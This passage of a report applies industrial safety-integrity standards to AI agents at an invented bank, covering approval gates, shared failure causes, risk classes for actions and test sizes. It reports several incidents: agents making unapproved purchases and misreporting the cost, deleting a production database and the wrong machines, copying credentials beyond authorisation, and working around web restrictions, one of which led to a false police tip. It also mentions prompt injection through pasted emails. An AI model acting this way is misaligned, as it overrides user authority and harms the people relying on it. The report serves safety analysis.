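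or once in 10,000 years. If the tolerable frequency is once in 500,000 years, the remaining gap is a factor of 50. The company could close it with an automatic shutdown that fails no more than one time in 50, which is in the SIL 1 range.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the cooling control and the alarm read the same temperature sensor, and the cooling usually fails because that sensor is faulty. The alarm then stays silent when the operator needs it, so it can't be counted as a layer of protection. Without the shutdown, bursts would happen once in 1,000 years. The gap grows to 500, so the shutdown has to meet SIL 2, one level higher than if the alarm were independent.

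### How cars, aircraft and medical devices are graded

Other industries grade functions by similar reasoning, but they measure different things and even disagree about which end of the alphabet is strict.

| Standard | Used for | Grades, lenient to strict | What determines the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Any industry | SIL 1 to SIL 4 | Size of the risk reduction needed |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | QM, then ASIL A to D | Severity, exposure and controllability |
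| DO-178C | Aircraft software | Level E to Level A | Worst effect of a failure on the aircraft |
| IEC 62304 | Medical device software | Class A to Class C | Worst injury the software could contribute to |

Under ISO 26262, severity is how badly a fault could injure people, exposure is how much of the time the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and controllability is how likely a typical driver is to prevent the injury. For example, losing the brakes on all four wheels is rated ASIL D, losing only the rear brakes is ASIL C, and tail lights are ASIL A. Functions that pose no unreasonable risk are rated QM, for "quality management", and need only the manufacturer's ordinary checks. Controllability resembles the detection and recovery terms in the bank's formula, since both lower the assessed risk when someone can step in before a failure does lasting harm.

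IEC 62304 allows parts of one program to have different safety classes. A developer who divides an infusion pump's software into items can give the item that stores display preferences a lower class than the one that sets the dose, but must explain why a fault in the display item cannot affect the dosing item.

DO-178C shows what a grade usually requires of a programmer, and its rules for testing do not set a failure rate. At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the program at least once. At Level B, they must also produce every possible outcome of each decision. At Level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can independently change its outcome.

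### Why a software level mostly prescribes rigour

Mechanical parts and circuits wear out at rates that engineers can estimate from past records. Software does not wear out, but every copy contains the same design faults, and a fault causes a failure whenever an input triggers it. Engineers call these failures systematic, to distinguish them from random ones. Redmill explains that nobody can prove a complex program free of such faults, and that testing it enough to be confident of a very low failure rate would take impractically long.

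In the standards, the level therefore mainly determines how carefully people must develop the software. According to Redmill, SIL 1 requires a quality system, documented and repeatable processes, thorough checking, and independent assessment. Higher levels require all of this and more. Assessors using a checklist from The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, look for evidence of a software development plan at every level and check that the strategy behind it reflects the SIL.

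Redmill mainly criticizes people for mistaking this effort for a result. A company that needs a SIL 2 system follows the SIL 2 process and then claims that its system is SIL 2. But a good process does not guarantee the target failure rate, and even if the system met the target, the company usually could not prove it. Suppliers add to the confusion by advertising "SIL 3 pumps", although safety depends on where and how the buyer uses the pump.

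He also gives examples of aspects of safety that a SIL does not cover. An air traffic control system crashed after a momentary loss of power and took about an hour to restart, leaving controllers with only an old radio system. They needed fast recovery, but a SIL measures reliability. A fire-suppression system can cause a disaster if it releases a smothering agent into a room full of people when there is no fire. A gate that blocks a request to freeze a stolen card also does harm by acting when it shouldn't, and its miss rate would not measure that harm.

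Redmill raises a further objection that applies to British companies, which must also reduce risk to a level that is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). They choose the SIL when they write the requirements but only discover what is reasonably practicable during design, so the target they chose may turn out to be weaker than the law requires.

Some engineers accept much of this but still defend the approach. Ladkin (2025), in *Baseline Safety Assessment for a Linux-based OS to SIL 3 /ASIL D*, says that software does have a numerical target, which follows directly from the SIL of the function it implements. Assessors don't enforce it because doing so is largely impractical. Others object to the view that systematic failures can't be treated statistically. *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, another post to the same list, argues that a statistical model is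 plausible for many systems if the user can show that its conditions hold.

Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, agrees with Redmill that there is no technical basis for linking the recommended techniques to a failure rate, and proposes one. If a program contains N dangerous faults, engineers test it for T hours under realistic conditions, and they fix each fault the first time it causes a failure, then the dangerous failure rate afterwards is at most

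N / (e × T)

where e is about 2.718. After 10,000 hours of testing, a program meets the SIL 1 limit of one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours only if N is at most 0.27. A fractional number of faults is really a probability, so this means about a 73% chance that the program has no dangerous faults at all. For SIL 4, the chance has to be 99.97%.

Bishop applied the formula to a real 200,000-line program whose developers had followed a process meant for SIL 1. They had found 25 dangerous faults before release, and he estimated that one or two remained. After 1,060 hours of final testing, the formula gave a guaranteed minimum of only 1,440 to 2,880 hours between dangerous failures, far short of the 100,000 that SIL 1 requires. The program then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure. That result is consistent with his estimate, but the run was much too short to show that the program met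 SIL 1. The system was still safe enough for its purpose, because other safeguards limited the effects of a dangerous software failure.

Short (2019), in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, looked for evidence in railway signalling, where thousands of SIL 4 systems have been in use for decades. He counted about 710 million hours of operation without an accident caused by an unsafe failure. To be cautious, he assumed that one had happened. Unsafe failures are more common than accidents, but railways rarely publish them, so he estimated the ratio of unsafe failures to accidents from British trains that passed red signals. There were about 500 potentially dangerous cases for each accident.

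The result was an unsafe failure rate between one per million and one per 10 million hours, which is the SIL 2 range. Short attributes this mostly to missing data. With plausible guesses for the equipment he could not count, the rate falls to about one per 100 million hours, at the edge of SIL 4. It is therefore unclear from his data whether SIL 4 methods deliver SIL 4 performance. The ratio taken from red signals also may not apply to signalling faults.

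An AI model's mistakes are also systematic, but many are frequent enough to count. Short argues that a design fault looks random to a user who doesn't know about it, because nobody can predict when the triggering input will arrive. The bank can therefore measure how often its agent gets transfers wrong, although rare failures still require a lot of testing. Redmill observes that engineers could use the required failure rate directly and drop the SIL. This suits agents well, because the bank needs a failure limit and evidence that the agent meets it, and an SIL label would add little to these.

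### When several functions share one model

In the scheme Redmill describes, the risk comes from the equipment and the system that controls it, and the safety function is preferably separate from both. At the bank, the accounts are the equipment, the agent controls them, and the gate on transfers is the safety function, so any SIL would belong to the gate. This supports separate limits for separate actions, since each hazard gets its own requirement and a harmless action gets no safety function.

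Designers can also put safety functions of different levels on one computer, or build them into the control system. They must then show that a failure in a lower-level function cannot disturb a higher-level one, a property car engineers call freedom from interference. If they cannot, every function must meet the highest level among them. An annex to the software part of the standard (IEC, 2010) describes ways to keep programs on one computer from interfering with each other. The usual methods stop one program from changing another's data or taking so much processor time that the other responds late.

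A language model has no such partitions. The same weights, the numbers adjusted in training, produce both the chat reply and the transfer request, and both depend on the same conversation. If a customer pastes in an email containing a fraudster's account number, the text can influence the next transfer even though the customer only asked for a summary. An update meant to make the agent friendlier could also change how it reads dates. The bank might test for both problems, but it could not rule them out.

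By the standards' logic, the bank would then have to develop the whole agent to the level that transfers require. Evidence good enough for chat is not good enough for a model that can also send money. The bank may still tolerate an error rate of 2% in answers about opening hours, since those answers can be wrong without affecting any payment. In practice, the required evidence about development does not exist for a large language model. EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, does not recommend AI at any integrity level. The more promising option is to keep the agent at a low integrity level and put the safety function outside it.

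### Separating the gate from the agent

O'Sullivan's *Safety integrity levels* describes the safety system in process plants as separate from the control system, with its own sensors and logic. The bank could build something similar for transfers. The agent would fill in a form with the payee, amount and date. A small program would then show these details to the customer in the banking app, wait for confirmation, and send the money.

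The program must get its information independently of the agent. If it compares the form with the agent's summary of what the customer wanted, it will approve any form that matches the summary, even when the agent misunderstood the customer. Similarly, if the alarm shares a sensor with the cooling control, both can fail together. Asking the customer avoids this, although customers may confirm without reading.

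Bishop's work also shows why a checker should be small. The number of faults tends to grow with the length of a program, so development methods that might leave three faults in 1,000 lines might leave 3,000 in a million. He estimated that the process behind his 200,000-line example could have met the SIL 1 target if the program had been 10,000 lines long. A checker that compares a payee with a form and an amount with a limit can be far shorter than that.

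Hard limits in ordinary code are simpler still. A cap of $5,000 per transfer works the same way whatever the customer or a fraudster writes, as long as the agent cannot change the cap. But a rule covers only what its author thought of. *Toward Safe LLM Agents (2026)*, a survey of ways to specify and enforce safe behaviour, notes that the rules themselves can be wrong, and that blocking individual unsafe actions can still leave the whole task unsafe. If the cap stops a $9,000 transfer to the wrong account, the agent may try again with two transfers of $4,500. A daily cap might catch this. Neither cap would catch the landlord's rent going out on Tuesday instead of Friday, since the payee and amount are correct.

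Separate credentials, the keys that let software use an account or service, prevent the agent from going around these checks. If the agent's key can only read balances, and only the small program holds the key that moves money, a fraudster who takes over the conversation can request a transfer but cannot send one. Separate credentials don't stop an honest mistake that passes the program's checks.

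The bank could also use one model for chat and another for transfers. This helps if the transfer model reads the customer's original words. If it receives only an instruction from the chat model, such as "pay the landlord $900 today", it will carry out any mistake in that instruction. The bank would also have to run and test two models, and customers may have to repeat themselves.

These remedies suit transfers because ordinary code can check an amount or an account number. Code cannot judge whether a reply to a suicidal customer is kind or dangerous, so a person or another language model usually has to check it, and a second model may miss the same problems as the first.

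### When the checker makes the same mistakes

A common-cause failure is a single fault that disables several safeguards. Engineers often estimate its effect by assuming that some share of each safeguard's failures comes from a cause that affects all of them. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of wrong transfers. If their misses are independent, 1% of wrong transfers get past both, which gives a risk reduction factor of 100. If half of each checker's misses come from a shared cause, 5% get past both for that reason, and another 0.25% get past both because their separate misses coincide. The factor falls to 19. A third checker of the same kind would raise it only to about 20, because all three would still miss the shared 5%.

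The IEC gives a method for quantifying the effect of common causes of hardware failure, such as heat or a shared power supply. Two models can also fail together because they share training data, a supplier or a way of misreading dates, but there is no standard figure for the proportion of failures that such causes produce. If the checker is a copy of the agent with different instructions, that proportion could be very large.

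Ordinary tests may not reveal this. Suppose the bank tests the checker by planting wrong transfers among correct ones, and the checker misses 5% of the wrong ones. In real use, the agent proposes 100 wrong transfers a month. Half result from ambiguous messages that the checker misreads in the same way as the agent, so it misses all 50, plus two or three of the others. Its real miss rate is about 53%, so it roughly halves the harm instead of cutting it by 95%, as the bank would expect from the tests. The bank can get a more realistic estimate by testing the checker on mistakes the agent actually made.

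Safety standards differ on whether two redundant components can meet a higher integrity level than either meets alone. Under ISO 26262, a manufacturer can sometimes build an ASIL B function from two redundant ASIL A parts, such as a pair of headlights, if they have no common point of failure. Def Stan 00-56, the British defence standard that Redmill examined, allowed two independent SIL 3 components to provide a SIL 4 function, with a SIL 4 component to combine them. IEC 61508 has no such rule, and Redmill was alarmed to hear someone apply a version of it to that standard and claim that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3".

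Bishop objected that IEC 61508 gave designers no credit for using two different programs, even if the programs rarely failed together. He wanted strict targets for the faults they share and looser targets for the rest. An operator with two checkers could apply the same idea by limiting how often both miss the same wrong transfer. The defence standard also capped the credit designers could claim for any single function, however reliable they believed it to be. A similar cap would make sense for a gate that depends on a language model, since the gate's miss rate can change with every model update.

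### What a miss rate means as risk reduction

One over a gate's miss rate is its risk reduction factor. A miss rate of 17%, a published figure discussed later with the evidence on approval gates, gives

1 / 0.17 ≈ 5.9

The gate would reduce the frequency of harm by a factor of about six, which is below the factor of ten where SIL 1 starts. The first bank's gate needed a miss rate of 1%, which corresponds to a factor of 100, the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

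| Miss rate | Risk reduction factor | Compared with the on-demand table |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | Below SIL 1 |
| 17% | 5.9 | Below SIL 1 |
| 5% | 20 | Within the SIL 1 range |
| 1% | 100 | Border of SIL 1 and SIL 2 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | Border of SIL 2 and SIL 3 |

A factor below ten can still be enough. The second bank accepts 20 wrong transfers a month out of 20,000. If its agent gets 0.5% of transfers wrong, it proposes 100 wrong ones, and a gate with a 17% miss rate lets 17 through, which is within the limit. If the agent gets 1% wrong, 34 get through, and the bank needs a better gate, a better agent, or both. The required factor is the agent's error rate divided by the failure limit, the same gap a plant engineer assigns to a safety function.

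This is only arithmetic, and even a good result would not give the gate a SIL. The on-demand table is for functions needed at most once a year, but a wrong transfer reaches this gate about every seven hours, so the hourly table would apply. Seventeen misses a month is one every 43 hours, more than 2,000 times the highest rate that SIL 1 allows. Bishop suggested that the scale for software should start at one dangerous failure in 1,000 hours, since many useful safety systems fall below SIL 1, but the gate would not meet that target either.

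Besides checking that the rate is within the right range, an assessor examines how the designers developed the function and whether it has enough redundancy, and the weakest result determines the level. The function includes everything from the sensor to the valve, or at the bank, from the customer's message to the payment system, so a miss rate for the checker alone covers only part of it. Ladkin similarly notes that only safety functions have SILs, not software by itself.

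Miss rates are also less stable than the failure rates of valves, which do not rise because someone is trying to burst the vessel. A fraudster can keep rewording a request until the gate lets it through. Redmill also considers it misguided to use SILs where safety is not at stake, as with most misdirected payments. He worries that such loose use misleads people about what a system has achieved. An operator that advertised a "SIL 1 gate" based on a 5% miss rate would mislead people in this way.

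### Standards and proposals that cover AI

The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, predates language models. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, a technical report known as TR 5469 and published in January 2024, was the first international guidance on combining the standard with AI. It covers three arrangements: AI inside a safety function, ordinary safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI that helps people design safety functions. A language model that checks transfers is an example of the first arrangement, and a hard cap on transfer amounts is an example of the second. Companies can choose whether to follow the report, according to *ISO/IEC TR 5469*, a page by the certification company Nemko.

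*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture (2026)* gives an example of the third arrangement. A language model helps translate written safety regulations into formal rules, which redundant hardware with predictable behaviour then applies. The model can still misread a regulation, but people have time to check the rule before a robot uses it. The paper does not claim that the system is ready for full certification.

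ISO/IEC is preparing the TS 22440 series, a more detailed successor to TR 5469. The comment period on a draft of the third part, which contains worked examples, closed in April 2026. A third edition of IEC 61508 should follow in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. BSI, the British standards body, has made public the draft of that edition's first part, which sorts AI into technology classes. Broadly, class I is AI that engineers can develop and review under the existing rules, class II needs additional methods, and class III has no known methods that are sufficient. The draft applies the standard directly to class I, and to class II together with the extra requirements in TS 22440.

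A large language model used as a safety function seems unlikely to qualify for class I, because engineers cannot review its weights as they would review a program. A bank can avoid this problem by keeping the safety function in ordinary code, which the existing rules already cover.

*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) proposes grades specifically for uses of language models in engineering, based on autonomy and impact. Autonomy has four levels, from assisting a person to acting without oversight, and impact has three. Together they give a risk level from minimal to high. The paper relates impact to the severity that car engineers assess, and autonomy to controllability, because a person who reviews the output can correct it. Under this scheme, if a bank lets its agent send transfers without approval, their risk level rises even if the agent is no less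 accurate. The scheme recommends stronger checks at each higher level but sets no failure rates, so the bank would still have to calculate its own.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent the lowest of five safety grades if 20% or more of its actions are unsafe, however well it performs otherwise. That is a very loose limit for payments. It also counts the agent's own unsafe actions, whereas SIL figures describe how often a safeguard fails.

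In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) compare proposed uses of agents in power grids, vehicles and robots, supercomputing, and communication networks. They find similar gaps in all four, including weak human oversight and a lack of standard tests for trustworthiness, and they want a common system of graded certification like those in aviation and the car industry. Industries would then not have to invent their own grades. The system would also have to account for functions that share a model, since the older systems grade functions that engineers can keep separate.

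## Sorting actions into risk classes, and the incidents that test the sorting

Safety engineers start from a hazard and work out a grade for the function that controls it. Companies that deploy AI agents usually start from a list of the agent's possible actions and sort them into a few risk classes, with the same controls for every action type in a class. The main schemes for doing this help an operator decide which actions need a gate, but they don't set failure limits, so the operator still has to calculate how good the gate must be.

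### Three sorting schemes

Partnership on AI sorts actions by their stakes, their reversibility and the agent's affordances, meaning what its design lets it do. Actions are high-stakes if they involve sensitive personal or financial data, could create legal liability, or affect someone's health or safety. Payments, deletions and sent messages count as irreversible. An agent has more affordances if it picks its own tools and remembers earlier sessions than if it follows a fixed workflow. Stakes and reversibility vary from action to action, but affordances belong to the whole agent. If the bank gives its agent long-term memory, every action needs closer monitoring, because an error the agent stores on Monday can end up in a transfer on Friday.

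OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes the policy for Operator, an agent released in January 2025 that used a web browser on a person's behalf. OpenAI sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. Operator could search for shoes freely but had to ask before buying them, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. It had to refuse bank transactions and stock trades. On email and other sites where mistakes could do more damage, it paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page.

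ChatGPT's later agent also asks the user before making a purchase and refuses bank transfers, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. Under that policy, the invented bank's agent could not send money at all. The bank has some reason to be less strict, because it runs the payment system and can build checks into it, whereas Operator worked through other companies' websites.

Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, offers a scheme for computer-security teams, with five classes of action: Read, Write, Send, Spend and Delete. The team gives each class a level of autonomy:

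- **Level 0:** a person does all the work.
- **Level 1:** the agent advises and a person acts.
- **Level 2:** the agent acts after a person approves.
- **Level 3:** the agent acts alone within set limits.
- **Level 4:** the agent acts alone and a person audits it afterwards.

In a summary for SANS, a security training company, Zeltser calls the step from level 2 to level 3 the biggest, because at level 3 the agent starts acting without approval. Teams set the levels separately for each workflow. An agent that restarts stuck services can safely kill processes by itself, but one investigating a break-in should ask first, because a process's memory may hold the only evidence.

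An action is a Write if the agent could undo every change itself, in the same system and with the authority it already has. Otherwise it is a Delete. Cutting a laptop off the network is a Write, because the agent can reconnect it. Emptying a mailbox is a Delete even if the company keeps a backup. Zeltser doesn't count backups because teams could then reclassify any dangerous action as a Write by adding a recovery system, and the classification would be wrong if that system failed.

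*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* instead gives deletions a lower irreversibility rating when there is a restore path. The two approaches differ little in practice while backups work, because Zeltser accepts a backup as a reason for more autonomy. But if the backups fail, a bank using Zeltser's classes already has a list of the actions it needs to stop.

### The bank's actions in Zeltser's classes

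The levels below are ones the bank might plausibly choose.

| Action | Class | Level | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a balance | Read | 4 | How many customers' accounts the agent can see |
| Freeze a card | Write | 4 | A wrong freeze could leave a traveller without money |
| Change an address | Write | 3 | The agent can restore the old address but cannot recall a card already posted to the new one |
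| Cancel a card | Delete | 2 | Whether a fast replacement makes the mistake minor |
| Send a transfer | Spend | 2, or 3 for small sums to known payees | What counts as small, and as known |
| Answer a question about fees | Send | 4 | Whether a wrong answer could lead to a costly decision |
| Reply to a customer in crisis | Send | Unclear | Waiting for approval could itself do harm |

Choosing the class is mostly easy, but choosing the level is harder. The address change resembles one of Zeltser's difficult cases, in which an agent grants someone a permission. Granting a permission is a Write because the agent can withdraw it, but doing so does not undo what the person did in the meantime. Zeltser advises keeping the class and recording the remaining risk beside it. A bank that has lost money to fraudsters who redirected customers' cards might prefer to treat address changes as strictly as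 transfers.

The table also puts replies to a question about fees and to a message from a suicidal customer in the same class, because Zeltser counts any communication with someone outside the team as a Send. To separate them, the bank has to give crisis messages their own workflow and have a program recognise which messages belong there. Even then, the five classes don't account for what happens if the agent waits, so they offer little help in choosing between levels 2 and 4 for a crisis reply.

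Other schemes are coarser. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* uses a matrix of nine cells, each defined by what an agent may do with data and how much freedom it has. An address change and a $9,000 transfer could both count as writing data.

Using only a few classes also understates differences in severity. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores violations as 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so the worst kind counts four times as much as the mildest. At the second invented bank, a wrong transfer costs 1,000 times as much as a bad chat reply. Three grades may be enough to decide which actions need approval, but the bank needs dollar figures to calculate failure limits.

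### Sorting by tool, by arguments or by context

A tool's name is a poor guide to an action's risk class. The bank's transfer tool can send $20 to a landlord the customer pays every month or $9,000 to a new account abroad. The command that deletes a temporary file can also delete the only copy of a customer database. In its early tests of Operator, OpenAI found mistakes that included a medication reminder with the wrong date. Partnership on AI lists scheduling as low-stakes and anything that affects health as high-stakes, so a medication reminder falls into both categories.

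An operator can sort actions more accurately than the tool's name alone allows by checking the arguments (the inputs the agent gives the tool) or the context, including the user's request and the agent's earlier steps.

| Basis for sorting | A mistake it can catch | A mistake it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Any transfer by an agent that should only chat | A large transfer to a stranger, if the agent may make transfers |
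| Arguments | $9,000 to a new payee | Rent that goes out on Tuesday instead of Friday |
| Context | Rent that goes out on the wrong day | A request that the checker misreads in the same way as the agent |

Checking context usually takes a person or a second model, so it costs more than using ordinary code to check tool names and arguments. The bank could use code to stop large or unusual transfers and a model to check the rest for mismatches.

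Tool names are least useful for sorting actions by risk when the agent can run code, since that one tool can do almost anything. Zeltser classifies code by its effects, so a script that reads files, sends email and deletes records needs permission for all three. If nobody can predict what a script will do, a person should inspect each run. When one action combines several risk classes, the strictest level applies.

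The right level can also change partway through a conversation. An email or web page may contain hidden instructions from an attacker, so Zeltser recommends that an agent that reads one either work within tighter limits or get approval for every action where a mistake would do serious harm or be hard to reverse. The bank's agent could normally send a $150 transfer alone, but it might need approval once the customer has pasted in an email.

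Reading can also give an agent more power than anyone intended. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a job that could not open its cloud files. GPT-5.6 Sol searched hidden stores of login credentials on the user's computer, copied access tokens to another machine and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the job running but had not authorised this. Searching and copying files are routine actions, so a check based only on which tool was used would probably have allowed them.

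The EU AI Act mostly classifies whole systems by their intended use. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and screening job applicants, but not sending payments. If the bank used its agent to assess loan applicants, the whole system would generally become high-risk, including the part that answers questions about opening hours. An agent that only answers questions and sends payments could stay out of that category, however large the payments. The bank may still set separate limits for different actions within a system, but the Act's categories don't specify what those limits should be.

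### How small risks add up along a path

Many tasks take an agent dozens of steps. If each of n steps fails with probability p, the failures are independent, and any one of them ruins the task, the task fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of twenty steps has an independent 0.5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. To keep the failure rate of the whole task at 0.1%, the bank would need each step to fail only about once in 20,000 attempts.

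The true rate could be lower. If the same misread message causes all twenty steps to fail together, the task fails only 0.5% of the time. Agents also correct some of their own mistakes, and if the agent repairs nine out of ten before they matter, the 9.5% falls to about 1%. Assuming the steps fail independently gives close to the worst case, because by Boole's inequality the total can't exceed 10%.

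An error in a lenient class can cause a failure in a strict one, which is the more serious problem for risk classes. The first invented bank accepts one error in 200 lookups and one wrong transfer in 100,000. Suppose the agent reads the payee's account number from a scanned invoice before each transfer, and the bank counts this as a lookup. The limit on lookups would allow 500 wrong account numbers in 100,000 transfers, 500 times the limit for wrong transfers.

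In tests, OpenAI found that its Operator agent almost always read long strings such as Bitcoin wallet addresses from the screen instead of copying and pasting them, and often got them wrong. Many account numbers contain check digits that let software reject most misreadings, but the digits don't help if the agent copies a valid number belonging to someone else.

The bank can avoid the gap by basing the limit on how the agent uses the result. A lookup that answers a customer's question can keep the lenient limit, while one that supplies a payee should count towards the transfer limit. It may not be clear during the lookup how the result will be used, so the practical place to check the account number against the original invoice is the gate on the transfer.

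### Incidents where the class was right

The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025) describes what happened when Fowler, a technology columnist, asked Operator in February 2025 to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Fowler had logged in to grocery sites that had a credit card on file. Operator found eggs for $13.19 on one site and bought them without asking. Fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43, but Operator reported it as $19.68.

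OpenAI had already classed purchases as requiring confirmation, and it told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The confirmation step depended mainly on the model's training, and OpenAI's tests had shown that the model sometimes failed to ask. Setting a stricter failure limit would have helped only if it had led OpenAI to enforce confirmation outside the model, for example with a program that blocks the payment page until the user approves. A spending cap would probably not have helped, because $31 is an ordinary grocery bill.

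Rabanser and colleagues report that in 2025 Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a production database, the live one that a business depends on, despite instructions forbidding it. Zeltser would class this as a Delete, and Partnership on AI would call it irreversible. The instructions had in effect set the limit at zero, so a stricter limit could not have helped. A login without deletion rights would have stopped the assistant. It could have kept those rights for test databases, which developers delete all the time, so the control should depend on the command and which database it targets.

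### Incidents where the target was wrong

An OpenAI employee gave GPT-5.6 Sol permission to delete three virtual machines (computers that exist only in software), numbered 1, 2 and 3. OpenAI reports that when the model could not find them where it looked, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead without asking. It killed running processes and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost, and stopped when the user objected.

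This was also a Delete, but a gate that checked only whether the agent was allowed to delete virtual machines might have let it through, because the user had already said yes. A stricter limit would have helped if it had triggered a check of the machines' names. A short program could have compared them with the user's list, if someone had saved the list when the user gave permission. The bank can do the same by recording the payee when a customer requests a transfer.

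OpenAI grades such behaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, and grade 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI has not observed grade 4 behaviour from GPT-5.6 Sol. Because grade 4 depends on the model's intentions, a careless action that destroys a year of work could rank below a deliberate one that does little damage. The bank would need to record the loss separately.

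The fourth incident happened during a test at Anthropic on July 18, 2026. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model submitted a tip that read in part, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and left the name and contact fields blank. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

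Submitting a form is a Send, whether it files a police tip or signs someone up for a newsletter. A stricter limit on all forms would have stopped the tip and many harmless submissions. A limit on sensitive sites alone would have worked if someone had included police tip lines, but nobody can list every sensitive page in advance when a program picks pages at random. Blocking every submission except on approved sites is safer. Anthropic went further and cut off web access in all its internal tests, according to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026). A laboratory can do that without losing much, but the bank's agent has to submit forms to do its job.

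Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this incident with others in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Anthropic says most of these cases involve persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. OpenAI also partly blames persistence for the increase in unwanted actions by GPT-5.6 Sol.

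This is evidence against relying only on separate limits. A single tendency led to actions in several classes, so if an operator tightens the limit on form submissions, the same tendency may appear elsewhere. Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, which could reduce failures in every class. Gates are still needed in the meantime and can be strictest where the damage would be greatest.

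### What incident reports leave out

None of these reports gives a failure rate, because none includes the number of similar actions that went well. Fowler's column is consistent with a rate of one unapproved purchase in 200, which would break almost any limit, and with one in ten million, which might satisfy a very strict one.

The incidents that become public are also an unusual sample. Fowler writes for a national newspaper, and another customer with the same complaint might have taken it only to OpenAI. The Philadelphia police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, more than eleven weeks later. People tend to notice when their data disappears, so the two deletions among the four incidents are not evidence that agents fail most often at deleting things.

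A developer or bank can better estimate a failure rate by counting both failures and attempts in its own logs. OpenAI found the deleted machines through an automated monitor of its internal traffic, and it says the absolute rates of such behaviour are low. It also warns that internal use differs too much from outside use for these results to directly measure safety elsewhere.

### Who should choose the class

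A stricter class usually makes an agent slower or more expensive to run, so the people who build and sell it have a reason to choose a lenient one. Fowler described a purchase that Operator should have paused for, but also complained in the same column that its constant pauses for information were one of its biggest limitations. Partnership on AI says that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent and questions whether market and policy incentives will support it. A compliance department may instead favor a strict class if it is blamed for losses but unaffected by delays.

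OpenAI trains GPT-5.6 to follow a fixed policy for high-risk actions, but developers who build on the model can supply their own rules about when it should ask for confirmation. Letting developers set these rules makes sense for the bank, which knows its customers and its refund process far better than OpenAI does. The fixed policy also gives some protection to customers of a less careful bank.

Zeltser wants each workflow to have a named person who is accountable for it and who alone can grant it more autonomy. Each grant expires on a set date, after which anything above level 2 drops back to level 2 until that person renews it. A significant change to the model also requires a new decision, because the agent qualified for its autonomy with the old model. Many organisations have much looser controls. Zeltser cites a 2026 SANS survey in which 41% of organisations used generative AI for security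 tasks under strict policy and 39% used it informally with no policy.

A named person inside the company still shares the company's incentives, and customers may bear part of the loss from a wrong transfer. The bank could have its risk department set the classes and let the product team propose levels of autonomy within them. It could also seek outside certification. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes autonomy certificates based on five levels, which describe the user's role when working with an agent. A single level for the bank's agent would not distinguish chat from transfers, so the certificate would need a separate level for each action type.

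The agent should not have the final say on an action's risk class, because an agent that misunderstands a request is likely to misclassify the resulting action too. GPT-5.6 Sol had permission to delete three machines but deleted three others, and it could have classed that deletion as authorised. An agent can still help by asking for stricter treatment than the rules require, as long as it cannot choose more lenient treatment.

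## How much testing each failure limit requires

An operator that sets a failure limit needs evidence that its agent meets it. A stricter limit requires more evidence, because a rare failure may not show up in a short test. An agent that gets one transfer in 1,000 wrong will complete a test of 100 transfers without a mistake about nine times out of ten.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, a clean result is good evidence that the true failure rate is lower than p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 therefore gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves reasonably open:

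p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because −ln(0.05) is 2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the agent fails during the test, the exact bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing no more than the observed number of failures is 5%. The bound is about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two.

| Failure limit | Trials if none fails | Trials if one fails | Trials if two fail |
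|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 |

The operator should choose a row and a column before the test starts. Suppose the bank plans 3,000 trials for its 0.1% limit on transfers, sees one failure, and decides to continue to 4,700. An agent whose true failure rate is exactly 0.1% now has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.7%.

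An agent that meets the limit can also fail the test. If its true failure rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. A bank that expects its agent to be only slightly better than the limit should plan a longer test that allows several failures.

### What small tests leave open

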